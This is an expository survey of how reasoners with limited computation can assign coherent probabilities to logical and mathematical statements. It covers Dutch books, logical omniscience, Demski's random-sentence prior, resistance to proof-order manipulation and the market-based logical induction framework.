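# Coherent probability assignments by AI systems with limited computation

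## Why full coherence requires unlimited computation

A set of probabilities is coherent when at least one probability distribution over the ways the world could be matches all of them. A forecaster who puts rain tomorrow at 70% and no rain at 40% is incoherent, because no distribution assigns both probabilities. Many philosophers and statisticians treat coherence as a minimum standard for rational belief. A careful person can often meet it for dice or weather, but for mathematics and software, full coherence can take more computation than any existing machine has, and in some cases more than any possible machine could have. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker standards that a real computer can meet, and for ways to measure how far actual systems, including language models, fall short of full coherence.

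*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple computer with one input wire and one output wire, running an algorithm that an observer knows. She can be unsure of the output because she doesn't know the input, which might depend on a coin toss she didn't see. She can also be unsure because she hasn't worked out what the algorithm does with the input. For example, it might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. She could work out the digit by thinking alone, but not the result of the coin toss. Uncertainty about what follows from things already known is called logical uncertainty.

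People often assign probabilities to mathematical facts they haven't worked out. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of pi and expects the reader to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. The digit isn't random, and nobody has even proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi in the long run. Similarly, before trying any divisors of a large number N, mathematicians put the chance that N is prime at roughly 1/ln N. The ordinary rules of probability forbid these assignments, even though they look sensible.

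### Probabilities as prices

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) lists three rules for assigning probabilities to sentences: every probability lies between 0 and 1, a logically valid sentence has probability 1, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. In mathematics, the reasoner also takes some axioms as certain, so every theorem has probability 1.

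These rules also require a consequence to be at least as probable as its premise. If A implies B, then A and "not B" cannot both be true, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. Since "not B" has probability 1 − P(B), it follows that P(A) ≤ P(B).

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti used bets to explain why probabilities should be coherent. He treated each stated probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at that price, whichever the other party prefers. A Dutch book is a set of such bets on which the reasoner loses whatever happens. De Finetti proved that, for a finite list of statements, no Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities are coherent.

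Suppose a reasoner gives both A and "not A" a probability of 0.6. A bettor sells the reasoner half a share of each, where a full share pays 1 if its statement is true, and collects 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the bettor pays out 0.5 and keeps 0.1 either way.

The size of that sure gain is a natural measure of how incoherent the numbers are, once something limits the stakes. Without a limit the measure is useless, since a bettor with any sure profit can multiply every stake by the same constant and make the profit as large as she likes, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, who use the measure on the forecasts of fifteen such models, cap the total stake at 1. The arbitrage profit is then

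$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_i b_i\,(w_i - p_i)$$

where p_i is the stated probability of statement i, b_i is the number of shares the bettor buys (negative if she sells), and w_i is 1 if the statement is true in world w and 0 if it is false. The bettor picks stakes, the worst world for her comes about, and she looks for the stakes that leave her best off even then.

This quantity also has a meaning that does not involve betting. It is the smallest number such that the whole set can be made coherent without changing any single probability by more than that number. In the example, lowering both probabilities from 0.6 to 0.5 makes them coherent and changes each by 0.1. No smaller limit works, because the two probabilities must fall by a total of 0.2.

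The largest profit that a bettor with one unit to stake can guarantee equals the size of the smallest repair, measured by the most it moves any probability. To see why she can't guarantee more, suppose a repair moves no probability by more than c. Under the repaired probabilities, each share is mispriced by at most c, so her average gain is at most c. She therefore gains at most c in at least one world. She can guarantee the size of the smallest repair because of the minimax theorem, by which she does equally well whether she commits to her stakes first or an opponent first commits to a probability distribution over the worlds. If the opponent goes first, her best reply is to put her whole stake on the statement whose price is furthest from its probability under that distribution, and her average gain is that gap. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that minimizes the largest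 gap, which is the smallest repair. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives the same short proof and credits the equivalence to earlier work, including a 2015 paper by De Bona and Finger.

Incoherence is often harder to spot than in the case of A and "not A". In an example from Finger, a doctor believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and finds each gene in 60% of patients. Checking two genes at a time reveals no conflict, because two genes at 60% each can together cover every patient, as the hypothesis requires. But if every patient has at least two of the three genes, the average per patient must be at least 2, and the data give an average of 1.8. A bettor who buys a sixth of a share in each gene at 0.6, and sells a sixth of a share at price 1 in each of the three claims that a patient has at least one of a given pair, is guaranteed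 a profit of at least 1/30. The smallest correction that restores coherence raises each gene's probability by 1/30 and lowers the probability of each claim about a pair by 1/30.

### Logical omniscience

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1+1=2" implies it, because in logic "A implies B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. A consequence is at least as probable as its premise, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the claim is false, its negation is a theorem and the claim gets probability 0. In both cases, the rules exclude a probability of 10%, the natural estimate for a reasoner that hasn't computed the digit.

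A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms is certain of every theorem, not only those about pi, however long the shortest proof. Knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs is called logical omniscience. Such a reasoner can be unsure only about independent sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. Yuan describes a coherent assignment as a probability distribution over models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A theorem is true in every model, and only sentences that are true in some models and false in others can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The reasoner can change her mind after accepting a new axiom, but never because she has found a proof.

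The arbitrage profit also depends on which worlds the bettor counts as possible. For someone who hasn't computed the digit, there are ten possible worlds, and a price of 0.1 for each digit is coherent. Someone who has computed it and found a 7 sees only one possible world. She buys the share in "7" for 0.1, collects 1, and has a sure profit of 0.9. If only that world counts, a wild guess that gave "7" a probability of 1 would have been coherent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe more generally in *Embedded Agency* that a reasoner can avoid every Dutch book only by knowing every consequence of her beliefs, because otherwise someone who has worked out different consequences can take her money.

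### Where the computation runs out

A computer can fail to be fully coherent for three reasons. Checking even a finite list of claims may take too long, no program can be coherent over all of arithmetic, and a single answer that is computable in principle may require too much computation.

Checking whether probabilities are coherent is hard even for a finite list of claims built from basic statements with "and", "or" and "not". Each combination of true and false for the basic statements is a possible world, so n statements give 2^n worlds, and fifty give more than 10^15. The probabilities are coherent if some assignment of weights to these worlds reproduces every number on the list. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that deciding this is NP-complete. A computer can quickly verify a "yes" given suitable evidence, but a method that always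 found the answer quickly would also quickly solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The evidence for a "yes" is short because, if any distribution fits m stated probabilities, so does one that gives weight to at most m + 1 worlds. The problem is hard because it includes satisfiability, a classic hard problem, as the special case where every probability is 1 and the question is whether all the claims can be true together.

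Checking coherence is NP-complete even when every claim joins at most two basic statements or their negations with "or", although a computer can settle satisfiability quickly for such claims. The proof encodes a colouring puzzle, in which each point of a network must get one of three colours and linked points must differ. It assigns a probability of 1/3 each to "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue" for every point, and probability 1 to the claims that no point has two colours and that no linked points match. The three colour probabilities for a point add up to 1, so any world with positive weight gives each point exactly one colour and solves the puzzle. Conversely, rotating the colours of a solution yields three worlds, and a weight of 1/3 on each reproduces all the assigned probabilities. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*,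 found the same complexity for a formal logic of probability statements.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so some problems can still be solved quickly. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a fast method for two-statement claims whose connections contain no loops, and Finger describes algorithms that generate worlds as they need them instead of listing all 2^n. Another option is local coherence, which checks only groups of related statements up to some fixed size. Dragonevskiy points out that this takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the list. However, local coherence misses conflicts spread over several groups. The doctor's numbers pass when each pair of genes is checked with the claim that links them, and fail only when all six are checked together.

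In arithmetic, no program can assign coherent probabilities to all sentences, however long it runs before each answer. Demski and Garrabrant use Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to show that no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. No such distribution exists because no program can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, even if any answer is accepted for the independent ones.

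Suppose a program S always halts, answers "yes" to every theorem and answers "no" to every refutable sentence. A second program D can contain a copy of S and refer to its own code. D runs S on the sentence "D outputs 0", then outputs 1 if S answers "yes" and 0 if S answers "no". If S answers "yes", D outputs 1. This finite computation can be verified step by step from the axioms of arithmetic, so "D outputs 0" is refutable and S should have answered "no". If S answers "no", D outputs 0, so the sentence is a theorem and S should have answered "yes". S therefore cannot exist, provided the axioms are consistent.

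A program that computed coherent probabilities for arithmetic would give us S, because it would assign 1 to theorems and 0 to refutable sentences, and we could answer "yes" to anything above one half. A program also cannot keep every probability within 0.49 of a coherent one, because the cut-off at one half would still work. So for any program that sets the prices, there is a sentence on which a bettor with enough mathematical knowledge can make a sure profit of at least 0.49 from a single share.

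Time and cost are the only obstacles to computing a single digit of pi, since a known procedure computes any digit. Yuan notes that nobody has the resources to compute the 10^100th digit. Even when the resources exist, using them may be foolish. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking took up a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage, that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. I. J. Good, and later Hacking, proposed weaker rules for reasoners with limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues later kept the Dutch book argument but allowed only bettors whose strategies run in polynomial time.

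### Coherent and wrong

Coherence can take very little computation for claims about the world, as opposed to theorems. A forecaster can pick one possible outcome and assign probability 1 to every claim that is true in it and 0 to every other claim, and no Dutch book can be made against her. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, which is fully coherent but almost certainly wrong.

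Calibration and the Brier score, unlike coherence, depend on what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if, for each p, a fraction p of the statements she gives probability p turn out true. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100. A forecaster who announces 90% for rain and 10% for no rain every morning is coherent but badly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.65. If she announces 20% for rain and 80% for no rain instead, she is coherent and calibrated, and her score is 0.16. Always announcing 50% for each would score 0.25, and perfect foresight would score 0.

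A predictor can also be calibrated without being coherent. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives the example of a predictor facing an event that happens half the time. When asked for the probability that the event will happen, it answers 0 or 1 and is always right. When asked for the probability that it won't, it always answers 1/2. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but each pair adds up to 1/2 or 3/2 instead of 1, so a bettor can lock in a profit of 0.25. Kato shows that calibration does guarantee coherence on average, and in this example both answers average 1/2. Incoherence that remains after averaging therefore proves miscalibration, but coherence doesn't prove accuracy. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) similarly cautions that, in its result on Dutch books spread over time, a sure loss does not imply that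 any of the predictions is empirically inaccurate.

Making probabilities coherent can still improve their accuracy. Dragonevskiy, extending a 2009 theorem of Predd and colleagues, shows that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, measured by squared differences, lowers the Brier score in every possible world. In Kato's example, the answers 0 and 1/2 become 1/4 and 3/4, and the average score over the two questions falls from 0.125 to 0.0625. However, the change makes one answer less accurate, since the predictor had correctly given the event a probability of 0 and now gives it 1/4.

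A reasoner with incoherent probabilities for the digits of pi cannot correct them by switching to the nearest coherent ones, because finding those requires computing the digits. Suppose a tenth of the digits in a distant stretch are 7s. A reasoner who gives each claim "this digit is a 7" a probability of 0.1 is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one who always answers 0.5. Both are incoherent by the full standard, which provides no way to identify the better guess until someone has computed the digits.

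## Coherence with known proofs and coherence in the limit

Good and Hacking proposed weaker rules, which require a reasoner's probabilities to respect only the implications she has established. Hacking's "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967) requires P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner knows that A implies B, so she may give 10% to each possible value of a digit of pi that she hasn't computed. Good had suggested a relaxation of this kind in 1950.

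Suppose a reasoner gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.4, and then finds a proof that A implies B. Her probabilities were acceptable before she found the proof, but now they violate Hacking's inequality. She could lower A to 0.4, raise B to 0.7, or move both to 0.55. All three changes satisfy the inequality, so it doesn't determine which one she should make.

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber treated logical implications as claims a reasoner can be uncertain about. For every possible implication, he added a basic statement, "A implies B", to the reasoner's language. He required only that B be true whenever A and "A implies B" are both true. The reasoner can then be 30% sure that A implies B. When she sees a proof, she updates by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new information, just as she would after learning how a coin landed.

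Garber wanted to solve the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it, and physicists still counted the anomaly as strong evidence for the theory. But if someone is already certain of the anomaly, conditioning on it with Bayes' theorem doesn't raise her probability for the theory. In Garber's version, she instead learns that the theory implies the anomaly. Suppose she gives the theory a probability of 20%, and thinks the implication has a 50% chance of holding if the theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. When she finds a proof of the implication, her probability for the theory rises to 0.1/0.18, or about 56%.

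Garber's reasoner must still be coherent about every combination of her statements with "and", "or" and "not", and checking this is already NP-complete. The method also doesn't supply the 50% and the 10%. According to the historical survey in Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction*, Ellery Eells found flaws in 1990 in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution. Eells also objected that de Finetti's betting test is implausibly strict, because passing it requires logical omniscience. Gaifman's "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" (2004) requires coherence only within a limited stock of sentences and deductions that the reasoner can handle, which resembles local coherence.

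All these proposals allow the reasoner to be uncertain about theorems, but they barely constrain how uncertain she should be. She could assign 99% to the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 9, and spread the other 1% over the other nine digits, without violating any implication that anyone has established about that digit. Savage thought each digit should get about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues identify this as the gap in the whole approach, which relaxes the inequality until a proof is found but leaves open which probabilities to assign before then.

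### Beliefs after unlimited thought

Other researchers started instead with the beliefs a reasoner should have after thinking forever, then looked for a program that gets ever closer to them. They built on Gaifman's 1964 proof that every coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of the consistent ways of labelling every sentence true or false.

Gaifman also proposed a condition on universal claims, that is, claims that every number has some property ψ:

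$$P(\text{every number has } \psi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P(\psi(0)\ \text{and}\ \psi(1)\ \text{and}\ \dots\ \text{and}\ \psi(n))$$

A reasoner who is certain of every finite batch of instances must also be certain of the universal claim. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted this condition because it helps a reasoner confirm general hypotheses from examples, such as "all ravens are black" from a long run of black ravens. They also wanted a principle they trace to the nineteenth-century mathematician Cournot. Its strong form requires a positive probability for every sentence that is true in at least one model, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

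Gaifman's condition and Cournot's strong principle conflict. An example is the sentence "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic". If the axioms are consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and a short calculation can confirm this for each particular number. Gaifman's condition therefore requires the sentence to have probability 0. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms can't refute the sentence, so it is true in some model of them, and Cournot's strong principle requires it to have positive probability. Hutter and colleagues adopt a weaker form of the principle and prove that some distributions satisfy both it and Gaifman's condition.

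No program can compute these distributions for arithmetic, or even approach them. The axioms settle by calculation every arithmetical sentence that doesn't contain "every" or "some". Gaifman's condition then extends certainty from the instances to the general claims, one quantifier at a time, until every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences, but a formula can describe anything that a program approaches in the limit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) use Tarski's theorem in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* to show that probabilities of this kind are not even definable in arithmetic. They then replace truth with provability, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

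### Drawing sentences at random

In 2012 Abram Demski gave up Gaifman's condition and obtained a coherent distribution that a program can approach. His method draws sentences at random, giving every sentence some chance of being drawn. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept, and discards the rest. After infinitely many draws, it has kept exactly one of each sentence and its negation. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is kept.

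A toy version has one axiom, "A implies B", and four sentences that are equally likely to be drawn: A, "not A", B and "not B". The first draw determines most of the outcome.

| First draw | What happens next | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The axiom forces B | 1 | 1 |
| not A | B and "not B" are equally likely to come first | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | A and "not A" are equally likely to come first | 1/2 | 1 |
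| not B | The axiom forces "not A" | 0 | 0 |

The averages are P(A) = 3/8 and P(B) = 5/8, so the consequence is at least as probable as its premise, as coherence requires. A program that hasn't yet taken the axiom into account would accept A followed by "not B", and would give A and B a probability of 1/2 each.

In arithmetic, the program can't always tell whether sentences are consistent, because a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to find. On day n it therefore searches only proofs up to a length that grows with n, and rejects any sentence for which it finds a contradiction. It eventually finds every contradiction, so its probabilities converge to coherent ones. The method also never rules out a sentence that the axioms don't refute, because any such sentence might be drawn first.

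But coherence in the limit constrains very little about the probabilities a method assigns on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program prg that a reasoner has not yet run on the input 7. A method can give probability 1 to both "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" until the computation finishes, correct itself that same day, and still count as coherent in the limit, because the limit does not depend on any finite number of days. People usually ask for a probability because running the computation would take too long, and coherence in the limit then guarantees nothing about the answer they get.

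### What no computable method can achieve

Some true universal claims also never reach probability 1 under Demski's method. One example is "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms", the negation of the earlier example. Every instance of this claim can be verified, but its probability stays below 1 because its negation has some chance of coming first in the draw and the axioms never refute that negation.

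In 2013, Will Sawin and Demski showed that every computable method faces a trade-off of this kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley released and summarized their result in *New report* (2014). Suppose a computable method becomes certain, in the limit, of every true claim that all numbers have some property that a program can check. Given some plausible coherence conditions, its limiting probabilities for certain short true sentences of the form "for every k there is an n such that…" must then be arbitrarily low.

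A sentence that refers to itself, by the same kind of device that let the program D contain its own description, shows why. Let P_n(S) be the probability that the method gives a sentence S on day n, and let Z be the sentence

"For every k ≥ 1, there is a day n after day k on which P_n(Z) is below 1/k."

Suppose Z is false. Then there is some k such that P_n(Z) is at least 1/k on every day n after day k. This claim is true, and a program can check it for each day, so the method becomes certain of it in the limit. The claim implies "not Z", so the probability of "not Z" also tends to 1, and the probability of Z tends to 0. This contradicts the claim that P_n(Z) stays at or above 1/k after day k.

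Z is therefore true, and its probability falls below 1/2, 1/3, and every other fraction 1/n on later and later days. Since the probabilities converge, they converge to 0, so in the limit the method assigns probability 0 to a true sentence. The only coherence the argument requires is that in the limit a consequence is at least as probable as its premise, and that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

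If a computable method is even weakly coherent in the limit and becomes certain of all true universal claims, it must therefore give some true sentence a probability of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a computable method that is fully coherent in the limit can't become certain of all true universal claims. The earlier proof that no program separates theorems from refutable sentences has a counterpart for the theory that takes every true universal claim as an axiom, and this counterpart covers programs that may change their answers finitely often. Hutter and colleagues gave up computability, while Demski's 2012 method and logical induction don't become certain of all true universal claims.

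### Reasonable numbers before the proof

In 2016 two groups at MIRI studied what probabilities a reasoner should assign to statements before she has a proof. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, considered a sequence of numbers that begins with 3^3 = 27 and 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and nobody is likely ever to know its first digit. But every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which says that the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). A sensible reasoner without time to compute the digit would therefore give "the third number starts with a 1" a probability of log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%.

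A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for "the nth number starts with a 1" tend to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. A programmer could simply write that number into the program, so the paper also defines a general test. It concerns sequences of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look, to any fast program, like tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Suppose a rule W, which takes K(W) bits to write down, quickly picks out some of the sentences. If r is the fraction of true sentences among its first m picks, the definition requires

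$$|r-p| < c\,K(W)\,\frac{\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

for some constant c that is the same for every rule. The right-hand side shrinks just slowly enough for a real coin to stay within it. A program passes the general test if its probabilities tend to p on every such sequence. That the first digits in the original example behave like coin tosses is a plausible conjecture, which the paper doesn't prove.

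Given a sentence, the paper's algorithm searches for a short program that describes a class of similar sentences, and counts how many of the sentences already decided in that class were true. It also searches for rules that pick out a subclass with a different frequency. If 30% of a class were true but a quick rule found a subclass containing the new sentence in which half were true, that would be a reason to move away from 30%. The algorithm then picks the probability for which the most damaging rule does the least damage. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this algorithm passes the general test. It is far too slow to use, because for the Nth sentence its running time can exceed the time limit it sets for individual programs by a factor of roughly N^4. It is also not designed to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit.

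*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) studies the relations between sentences instead of their frequencies. Its standard applies to sequences in which a program can generate the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. The main condition covers any three such sequences for which the axioms prove, for each n, that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. The sum of the probabilities that the method gives these three sentences on day n must tend to 1 as n grows. Two smaller conditions require that the probability of a contradiction tend to 0, and that probabilities converge along any such sequence in which each sentence implies the next.

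These conditions apply even when the proofs are far too long to find by day n. Suppose a fast program lists theorems, and the length of the nth theorem's shortest proof grows faster than exponentially with n. Each theorem forms a triple with two copies of a contradiction, and exactly one of the three is true. Since the probability of the contradiction tends to 0, the probability of the nth theorem on day n must tend to 1. By a similar argument, the probabilities of provably equivalent sentences approach each other, and the probabilities of k sentences of which exactly one is true add up to 1 in the limit. An inductively coherent method can't keep giving probability 1 to both "prg(n) = 0" and "prg(n) = 1" as n grows.

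To meet the standard, the paper changes Demski's method to draw random programs instead of single sentences. The new algorithm treats everything a program prints as a list of claims and keeps or rejects the whole list. A single short program can print an entire sequence of theorems, so the nth theorem no longer has to be drawn separately, and the chance of drawing the program on a given try doesn't shrink as n grows. After enough draws, the algorithm has almost certainly drawn this program and thrown out any earlier ones that contradict it. From then on, it accepts each theorem about as soon as the program prints it.

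The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation. On day n it uses 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each, and the probability it outputs is an average over all possible values of those bits. On day 5 there are already 1,024 bits, so a computer that calculates the average directly has to go through more than 10^308 combinations.

Inductive coherence also doesn't guarantee the answer Savage wanted for pi, a probability of 1/10 for each possible digit. It makes the ten probabilities for the nth digit add up to nearly 1 on day n, but its conditions don't require them to be equal. The two papers of 2016 thus solved different parts of the problem, and *Inductive Coherence* says that it wasn't yet clear how to combine them. Logical induction, which followed the same year, obtains both results from a single betting condition.

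Sampling programs causes a further problem when some of the sentences report observations. *Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision* considers a biased coin whose results the method receives as new axioms. A program that guesses heads 70% of the time may have the right frequency for the coin. But if it guesses all of the first ten tosses, it has only about a 0.2% chance of matching a particular record of seven heads and three tails. A program that guesses just one of the ten tosses is far more likely to match the record. As results accumulate, the method rejects most of the programs with the right frequency, and the prediction for the next toss comes to depend mainly on programs that rarely guess.

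### Someone else chooses the proofs

So far the reasoner has taken proofs in whatever order they arrived. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski asks what happens when someone else chooses the order but shows her only correct proofs. Demski assumes that her probabilities are computable and respect "and", "or" and "not", that she gives no theorem a probability of 0, and that she updates by Bayes' theorem on each theorem she sees. Demski proves that the person choosing the order can push her probability for any sentence she is still unsure of as low or as high as they like.

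The simplest version of the proof, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, begins by finding a theorem t that the reasoner would consider at most 50% likely if x were true. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise her conditional probabilities would be above one half for every theorem and below one half for every refutable sentence, and a program could use them to separate the two, which is impossible. The manipulator then shows her a proof of "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is one.

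When she updates by Bayes' theorem, she rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which made up at least half of the probability she gave to x. She keeps all the cases where x is false, so the odds of x (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) fall by at least half. In the toy example before the axiom, A and B are independent and each has a probability of 1/2. If she updates on "A implies B", three of the four equally likely combinations remain. A is true in one of them, so its probability drops to 1/3.

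Her new probabilities are computable too, so the manipulator can find another such theorem and repeat the step. Ten rounds lower her belief in x from 50% to below 0.1%. To raise it again, he lowers her belief in "not x" the same way, and he can keep raising and lowering it for as long as x remains undecided. Demski points out that x may be a sentence that somebody later proves, so she can be badly wrong about a question that has a definite answer.

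The manipulator never lies, but he withholds the theorem "not x implies t", which holds for the same reason. If he showed her both implications, she would learn exactly that t is true, and in the toy example A would return to 1/2. Something similar may happen in real mathematics. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski remarks that learning of this implication may lower someone's belief in the axiom.

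Demski worries less that hostile outsiders will mislead a reasoner than that it will mislead itself, since its own search for proofs also finds theorems in a particular order. He had hoped to avoid this problem by having the reasoner update on the fact that t is provable instead of on t itself, and his original theorem was about such a reasoner. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he later called the assumptions behind that model highly questionable. The simpler version of the theorem doesn't depend on them.

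Sam Eisenstat then found a prior (a set of starting probabilities) that resists the manipulation, and Demski presents this prior in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It uses the 2012 method of drawing sentences, but rejects a sentence only for contradictions that follow from "and", "or" and "not" alone. It also treats the sequence of draws as the order in which nature announces truths. When a proof of "A implies B" arrives, the reasoner updates on the implication being the next sentence nature announced, not merely on its being true. In the toy example, this changes the probability of A to 3/8 instead of 1/3, because the remaining draws go exactly as in the table.

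With this change, A's probability can't fall below the chance of drawing A as long as nothing announced so far rules A out, because A could be the next sentence drawn. By the same reasoning, it can't rise above 1 minus the chance of drawing "not A" unless "not A" has been ruled out. If A has a 1% chance of being drawn each time, its probability stays at 1% or more however many implications the manipulator reveals.

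Her probabilities also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. For any sentence x, take a finite list that includes x and is long enough that the combined chance of drawing a sentence off the list is less than a hundredth of the chance of drawing x. Then x is drawn before any sentence off the list with probability above 99%, so whether she accepts x depends almost entirely on how the listed sentences relate to each other. A finite list allows only finitely many combinations of true and false, so after some day the announcements rule out no more of them. From then on, new theorems can change the probability of x by at most about one percentage point, and a longer list makes this margin arbitrarily small. The limit depends on which sentences nature eventually announces but not on their order, and it is fully coherent if those sentences include every theorem.

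A reader commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account of the result, objects that the protection is weak for most sentences. The sentences' chances of being drawn add up to 1, so at most a hundred can have a chance of 1% or more. The floor is lower for all the others, and a manipulator may still be able to move the reasoner's belief in them across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Another comment calls the solution "a bit cheaty", because under the prior the next sentence always comes from the same fixed source. Even after seeing a thousand implications chosen to make A look bad, the reasoner doesn't expect the next one to be chosen that way. Demski had reported a suggestion that she should model how someone selects the proofs she sees, as she would if she suspected that a person drawing balls from a pit was showing her only the blue ones, but he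 had not found a good way to do it.

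## Logical induction, a market in mathematical statements

Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed logical induction in 2016. Its main guarantee holds no matter which program supplies the proofs, in what order, or how fast. Eisenstat's prior resists manipulation only because the reasoner assumes that truths come from one fixed random source, an assumption that logical induction does not make.

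Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty, such as calibration and coherence in the limit. They designed their method for only two of them: a program can compute the probabilities, and nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. They prove that ten more follow. The method lacks three of the other five, including efficiency, and it is unclear whether it has the remaining two.

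One betting condition can imply so much because a trader can profit from any mathematical pattern that a fast program can find, if prices don't already reflect it. Prices that leave no such profit must therefore reflect all of these patterns. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, describes the result as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

### Prices, proofs and traders

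Each day the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language. In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, it lists finitely many sentences with their prices, and every other sentence has a price of 0. They picture a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Writing the prices down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time.

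By day n, a deductive process has released a finite set D_n of proved sentences, and it never withdraws any. For example, D_n could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

In this theory, a world is any assignment of true or false to all sentences. A world is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. For example, one may make "every number has property ψ" true and "5 has property ψ" false, because the theory treats the first sentence as a basic statement until D_n contains a theorem that links the two. A limited reasoner can check this weak notion of possibility because, for any finite list of sentences, a program can go through the combinations of true and false and discard those that conflict with D_n.

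For each day, a trader produces a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day into numbers of shares to buy, with negative numbers for sales. The formula may use prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by numbers no smaller than 1. One trader might compare the prices of A and "not not A". If A is cheaper by 0.1, it buys a tenth of a share in A and sells a tenth of a share in "not not A". The two shares pay the same in every plausible world, so the trader makes a profit of 0.01.

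An efficiently computable trader must produce its formula for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would allow cruder prices that take less time to compute.

After n days, a trader's net worth in a world W is

$$\sum_{i\le n}\ \sum_{\phi}\ T_i[\phi]\,\bigl(W(\phi)-P_i(\phi)\bigr)$$

where T_i[φ] is the number of shares in φ that it bought on day i, P_i(φ) is the price that day, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. The trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

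Suppose the price of "1+1=2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10, then on day 9 some worlds in which the trader has lost $4.50 are still plausible. On day 10 those worlds are no longer plausible, and the trader's ten shares, bought for $5, are worth $10. It then gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the prices. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, a trader who buys it at 50 cents every day could gain or lose without limit, and so does not exploit the prices.

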